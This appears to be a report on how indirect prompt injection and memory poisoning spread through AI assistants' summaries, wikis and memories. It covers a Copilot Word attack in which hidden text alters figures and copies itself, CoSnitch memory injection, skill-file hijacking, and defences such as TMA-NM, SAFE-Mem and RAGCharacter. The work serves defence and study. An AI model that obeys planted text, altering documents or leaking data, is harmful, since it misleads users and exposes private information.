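Vendors could learn much more, because they run the service for many companies. After fixing a flaw, a vendor could search stored mail and retrieval logs for earlier attempts to exploit it. Publishing how many mailboxes it searched, how far back it looked and what it found would make a statement such as "No customers affected" much more informative.

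A company could also use logs to measure how often outside text reaches prompts. For each answer, the assistant would record which passages it retrieved and whether anyone outside the company could have written them. The company could then send harmless test messages from an outside address and measure how often employees' normal questions retrieve them. That would give a real figure for *r*, which the demonstrations don't provide. Counting actual attackers would still require finding the texts they planted.

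## Whether a document's origin survives when the assistant writes the next one

Approved lists and integrity labels depend on knowing where a text came from. But employees now save summaries and drafts that an assistant wrote, and a wiki or shared drive records the employee as the author. If part of a draft came from a stranger, the record doesn't show it.

### A stranger's claim in three documents

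Suppose a stranger posing as a tent maker emails the camping chain and claims that customers now have 300 days to return its tents. The email contains no hidden instructions. One of the wiki's 12 editors asks the assistant to summarise the month's mail from suppliers, skims the summary and saves it to the wiki.

Later, the support manager asks the assistant to draft a returns guide. The assistant retrieves the refund policy and the wiki page, and writes that customers have 30 days, or 300 for that maker's tents. The colleague reviewing the guide looks for the exception in the wiki, finds it and approves the guide.

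The table uses the chain's trust levels, from 1 for outsiders' text to 3 for approved text.

| Document | Recorded author | True source of the 300-day claim | Recorded level | Level of the true source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Outside address | The stranger | 1 | 1 |
| Wiki summary | Wiki editor | The stranger | 2 | 1 |
| Returns guide | Support manager, with a colleague's approval | The stranger | 3 | 1 |

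Everyone except the stranger acted honestly and within their permissions. A clerk who asks about tents now gets an answer that cites an approved guide with a genuine signature. The guide and the wiki page make the same claim, so a defence that counts agreeing documents would treat one stranger's claim as two sources. Deleting the email would leave both copies of the claim in place.

The low-water-mark rule would have kept the guide at level 1 only if the email's label had moved with its text. The chain labels whole sources, so the summary got level 2 because it was in the wiki. The same loss can happen inside an index, as it did in Yingyan He's tests with the descriptions that the indexing software wrote.

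### The Word case

The stranger's claim spread because two employees happened to reuse it. Hidden instructions can make the assistant do the copying, as data scientist Håkon Måløy showed in En Klype Salt's *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026). An employee drafts a report in Microsoft Word and gives Copilot an outside document as a source. Hidden text in that document leads Copilot to change figures in the report and copy the hidden text into it. If a colleague then uses the report as a source, the same can happen to the colleague's document, even if the original document is gone.

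Måløy points to an earlier demonstration, Morris II (2024), in which prompts copied themselves between AI email assistants. He believes his own is among the first public demonstrations of such spread through ordinary documents in a widely used office product.

He gave Microsoft 90 days before publication and extended the period twice, to 144 days.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 6 | Måløy reported the flaw |
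| March 31 | Microsoft confirmed it and began work on a fix |
| April 3 | Microsoft released its first mitigation, a new editing mode called "Edit with Copilot" |
| April 9 | Måløy found that his original text no longer worked, but a new version that altered financial figures did |
| June 8 | Microsoft asked him to delay publication until July 15 |
| July 14 | Microsoft released its second mitigation, an upgrade of the underlying model to GPT-5.5 |
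| July 15 | Måløy reproduced the attack, including the copying, with the newer GPT-5.6 |
| July 28 | Måløy published a general description without the exact text |

A better model was reasonable to try, since planted instructions never worked on GPT-5.5 in the tests of CaMeL. The result with GPT-5.6 suggests that those tests don't cover everything a determined person can write.

At publication, the attack still worked with every mitigation in place, and customers could not fully block it themselves. Two days later, Constantin (2026) reported the same in *Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure*. No report of a fix seems to have appeared since. Microsoft can change Copilot on its servers without announcing it, so it isn't clear whether the attack still works.

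Måløy advises users to review outside documents before giving them to Copilot, and to review the results before sharing them. Comparing the figures with the originals would expose the changes, but reading a document in the ordinary way won't reveal hidden text. A plain-text editor would show text hidden by its colour or font size, because it ignores both.

How far such text spreads depends on how often people reuse documents. Suppose employees use each affected document as a source for *m* new ones, and the hidden text survives in a share *s* of those. Each affected document then produces an average of

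*R* = *ms*

new ones. If *R* is below 1, a single planted document leads to an average of 1/(1 − *R*) affected documents, including itself. With four reuses and a survival rate of 20%, *R* is 0.8 and the total is five. At a survival rate of 30%, *R* is 1.2 and the number can keep growing. The same arithmetic applies to a false fact without instructions, such as the 300-day claim.

### Memory and skill files

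Outsiders can also write indirectly to the notes an assistant keeps in its memory. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes three flaws in Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Microsoft's assistant, one of which let a web page add to that memory. When a user asked for a summary of the page, Copilot gave one that looked normal but also stored a note written by the page's author. The note stayed until the user deleted it, even if they changed their password. In one demonstration, Varonis planted the claim that a known security flaw posed no risk.

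Varonis reported the flaws in December 2025, and Microsoft fixed them in August 2026. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* gives their severity as 8.8 out of 10. Varonis saw no evidence of real attacks, but it says a change to memory left no log entry that security software would flag, so such evidence would have been hard to find.

Companies have more control over Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business version. According to Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026), the software scans text for planted instructions before storing it and checks that explicit requests to store something match what the user wanted. It records each memory update in the company's audit log, and administrators can search for and remove stored items. Microsoft aims for a full trail from the source text to the memory and on to later answers, but doesn't claim to have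 achieved it. Embrace The Red's account of flaws in both the business and consumer versions, which Microsoft has patched, also covers memory.

Some companies also try to write to an assistant's memory, using website buttons that prompt it to remember them as a trusted source. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) found these buttons by reviewing 60 days of links in email. The companies were all real businesses, and free software made the buttons easy to add. Microsoft points out that many of the sites also carry public comments, so an assistant that has stored a site as trustworthy may extend that trust to whatever a stranger posts there.

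Attackers can also target the skill files that agents load for particular tasks. Heil (2026), in *When Your AI Assistant Follows the Wrong Instructions*, recounts a conference demonstration involving Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft agent that keeps each user's skills in their OneDrive folder. The attacker tricked a fictional executive into giving them access to her account, then replaced the skill that summarised her newsletters. The new version still produced the summary, but also collected private information.

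This attack resembles the insider cases more than CoSnitch, because the attacker first had to take over an account. The method took much trial and error to build and worked for about two months. It shows that an agent may trust a file because of where it is stored, regardless of who wrote it. Heil recommends giving every skill an owner and tracking changes to it.

### Binding trust to the first source

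One proposed remedy is to record a text's origin when it first arrives and never let rewriting make that origin appear more trustworthy. In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck (2026) uses "laundering" to mean losing the record that a text came from an untrusted source, and describes three ways it can happen: the agent may rewrite a stranger's text as its own note, a trusted tool may repeat the text, or several planted texts may seem to confirm one another.

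Louck's system, TMA-NM, works outside the language model:

1. When a text enters memory, the system labels it according to the channel it came through, whatever the text contains.
2. Any note or tool result based on that text gets the lowest label among its sources.
3. Before an important action, such as a payment, the system checks whether a key value came from untrusted text.
4. If it did, the action goes ahead only if two independent trusted sources confirm the value, or if the user authorises that exact action.

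If an email gives new bank details for a supplier, a match in both the company's supplier register and the bank's own checking service counts as confirmation, but a second email with the same details doesn't.

The central requirement is

*D*(*τ*(*x*)) ≤ *D*(*x*)

where *D*(*x*) is the trust given to text *x*, and *τ* is any combination of the three kinds of laundering. Louck used a program to check every reachable state of a small model with three memory slots and up to two sessions. The rule prevented unauthorised actions in all 3,270 states. Without a label at the moment of storage, the program found a way to break it.

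Louck then ran attacks on eight models from six developers.

| Defence | Success of direct attacks | Success after laundering | Legitimate but unconfirmed actions carried out without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Judging the content | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Tracking links between texts | 0% | 47% | 0% |
| Information-flow control within one session | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 0% |

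All five allowed every legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed. The cost of TMA-NM is that users have to confirm the rest.

The comparison somewhat favours TMA-NM, because Louck built the versions of the rival defences that were tested. The version modelled on CaMeL and FIDES treats everything in memory as clean, so it couldn't do better than no defence here.

Another test provides more direct evidence that origin can survive rewriting. Louck connected TMA-NM to Mem0, a commercial memory system that rewrites and merges what it stores. Attacks succeeded in 50% of trials without protection and in none of 96 with it. The origin labels survived because TMA-NM kept them in a separate record that Mem0 couldn't alter.

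Adding labels later is much harder. Louck tested a system that tracks links between texts, using notes whose origin it couldn't determine. When the system allowed these notes, attacks that used the agent's own summaries succeeded 78% of the time. When it refused them, those attacks failed, but so did every legitimate action based on notes of unclear origin. A company that starts labelling today faces the same choice about every older page on its shared drive.

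TMA-NM also depends on labels being correct and confirming sources being independent. When an attacker controlled two independent trusted sources, 67% of attacks succeeded. Anything the user types counts as trusted, so a clerk who pastes a stranger's email into the chat could give that email the clerk's authority. Louck protects the assistant's actions but not its answers, so the assistant could still tell the clerk that tents have a 300-day return period.

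### Deciding what each claim can be used for

Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Mem*, extend the idea to answers. Their system splits texts into single claims and ranks each one by how much it could affect the assistant's behaviour:

description < attribute < preference < rule < permission

A description reports what somebody wrote. An attribute is a fact about a person or thing, and a permission changes what the assistant may do. Each claim also has an authority, the highest rank that its source can establish, and the system uses the lower of the two:

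level(*c*) = min(kind(*c*), authority(*c*))

A web page, email or other document can establish only a description. The user's own words can establish any rank, but only for that user.

The assistant may use a claim only if its level is high enough for the question. The stranger's email is a description, so it could help answer "What did the tent maker write about returns?" but not "How long do our customers have?", which needs a rule. If the assistant writes a summary while the email is in its prompt, the summary is also a description.

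Li and colleagues tested this on MPBench, a set of 6,240 cases in which an assistant reads a document and may later act on what it remembers.

| Measure | GPT-5.6-terra | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Qwen3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, no defence | 26.7% | 49.8% | 10.9% | 41.1% |
| Attack success, TMA-NM | 2.7% | 2.4% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Attack success, SAFE-Mem | 2.6% | 6.2% | 1.5% | 1.9% |
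| Requested memories recalled, no defence | 75.9% | 79.5% | 71.5% | 78.3% |
| Requested memories recalled, TMA-NM | 9.6% | 9.6% | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| Requested memories recalled, SAFE-Mem | 86.3% | 85.9% | 84.3% | 83.1% |

The poor recall for TMA-NM is consistent with Louck's results, because Li and colleagues used it to withhold whole memories, while Louck's version checks only the key values in an action. When Li and colleagues applied it to key values alone, 39.4% of attacks succeeded, because most of the attacks targeted answers rather than actions.

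With GPT-4o-mini, SAFE-Mem stored planted claims in 57.6% of attack cases, but the claims reached the prompt for the later question in only 2.8%. A rival defence that looks for agreement among memories let through 36% of attacks when there were three reworded copies of the planted text and 68% when there were five, while SAFE-Mem's rate stayed below 8%. This matters for the returns guide because each new summary adds another copy that seems to agree.

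In a separate test with patient records, one user of a shared memory tried to make the assistant fetch the wrong patient's data for another user. The assistant drafted the wrong request 72% of the time, but SAFE-Mem blocked them all.

The system relies on a language model for some decisions. GPT-5.6-terra was right 94% of the time about whether a question needed more than a description. Its judgements about what users had asked it to remember matched human reviewers' 84% of the time. A user who asks the assistant to remember a false claim also gives that claim the user's authority.

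SAFE-Mem would need changes before the camping chain could use it for shared documents, because it treats every document the assistant reads as external. Even the real refund policy would count only as a description. The chain could add a trusted channel for approved documents, but the returns guide would then come through that channel with the stranger's claim in it. To prevent this, the wiki and Word would have to keep the assistant's labels when someone saves a draft.

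### Tracing a wrong answer back

If a customer returns a tent after 200 days and the clerk realises that something is wrong, several tools can look for the text behind the wrong answer. RAGForensics uses a second model to pick out the poisoned passages among those retrieved, removes them and searches again until none remain. RAGOrigin scores each passage by its similarity to the question and its influence on the answer.

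*Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) presents RAGCharacter, a tool that tries to trace a wrong answer to the exact words that caused it. The tool saves the full prompt behind every answer. When someone reports an error, it hides one passage at a time, reruns the model and looks for the passage whose absence changes the answer most. It then does the same with sentences and phrases in that passage.

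Cui and Liu score the result from 0 to 1, where 1 means the tool marked all of the planted text and nothing else. Across five kinds of attack, RAGCharacter averaged 0.86 to 0.98 on Natural Questions and 0.69 to 0.96 on MS MARCO. The older tools scored below 0.35, mainly because they mark whole passages. Versions that Cui and Liu adapted to mark shorter text did better but still fell short, scoring at most 0.82.

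All five kinds of attack put planted text directly into the index. If the assistant has already rewritten that text into the returns guide, RAGCharacter should still find the sentence that misled the clerk, but it would trace the sentence to the guide and not to the stranger's email. RAGCharacter searches only the prompt that produced the clerk's answer, and that prompt never contained the email.

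To trace the text back to the email, the company would need the saved prompts from when the assistant drafted the guide and the wiki page. It could then repeat the search for each draft, going from the guide to the wiki page and then to the email. If an employee had copied the text by hand at any step, or the company had deleted one of the prompts, the company could not trace the text past that step.

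To clean up the error, someone also has to find every document and stored memory that came from the email. If the manager corrects only the guide, the next draft may pick up the 300 days from the wiki page again. Without a record of what was based on the email, the company can search for the claim itself, but a search for "300 days" would miss a page that gives the period as "about ten months".

Software that looks for poisoning in advance may struggle with the copies. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that checks whether the same influential words recur across the retrieved passages. With balanced settings, it caught more than 80% of poisoned sets and wrongly flagged 13% of ordinary ones. When several unpoisoned passages supported the same answer, it wrongly flagged 39%. An assistant that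 keeps summarising the same policy would produce many such passages.

### When nobody attacks

The same problem can arise without a stranger. The assistant might misread a supplier's genuine email, or leave out the exception for sale items when it summarises the refund policy. If an employee saves the summary, the error becomes part of a company document, which the assistant can later cite to support the same error.

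Li and colleagues note that losing track of a source can cause errors without an attacker, as when an assistant takes a statement about one person as a fact about another. They tested 2,607 harmless cases in which a document only suggested something about the user. Without a defence, the assistants later stated the suggestion as fact in 54% to 65% of cases, depending on the model. With SAFE-Mem, they still did so in 49% to 52%. Some of the suggestions may have been reasonable guesses, and the tests used personal assistants rather than company wikis, so the figures don't show how many company pages contain errors.

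Even a low error rate can add up. If the camping chain's staff save 200 AI-written pages a week, and 2% contain a serious mistake that nobody notices, the knowledge base gains about 200 faulty pages a year. Most would do little harm, since an accidental error is as likely to be about a forgotten meeting as about the refund period. But the faulty pages would have no suspicious sender to investigate and no hidden instruction for a filter to find.

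The chain could reduce the problem by marking every page an assistant helped write and linking it to the documents the assistant used. For policy questions, the search could then rank the original above any summary of it. The chain could also keep AI-written pages out of the index until someone has compared them with their sources. This is slower than skimming them, but it would have given the wiki editor a reason to call the tent maker.
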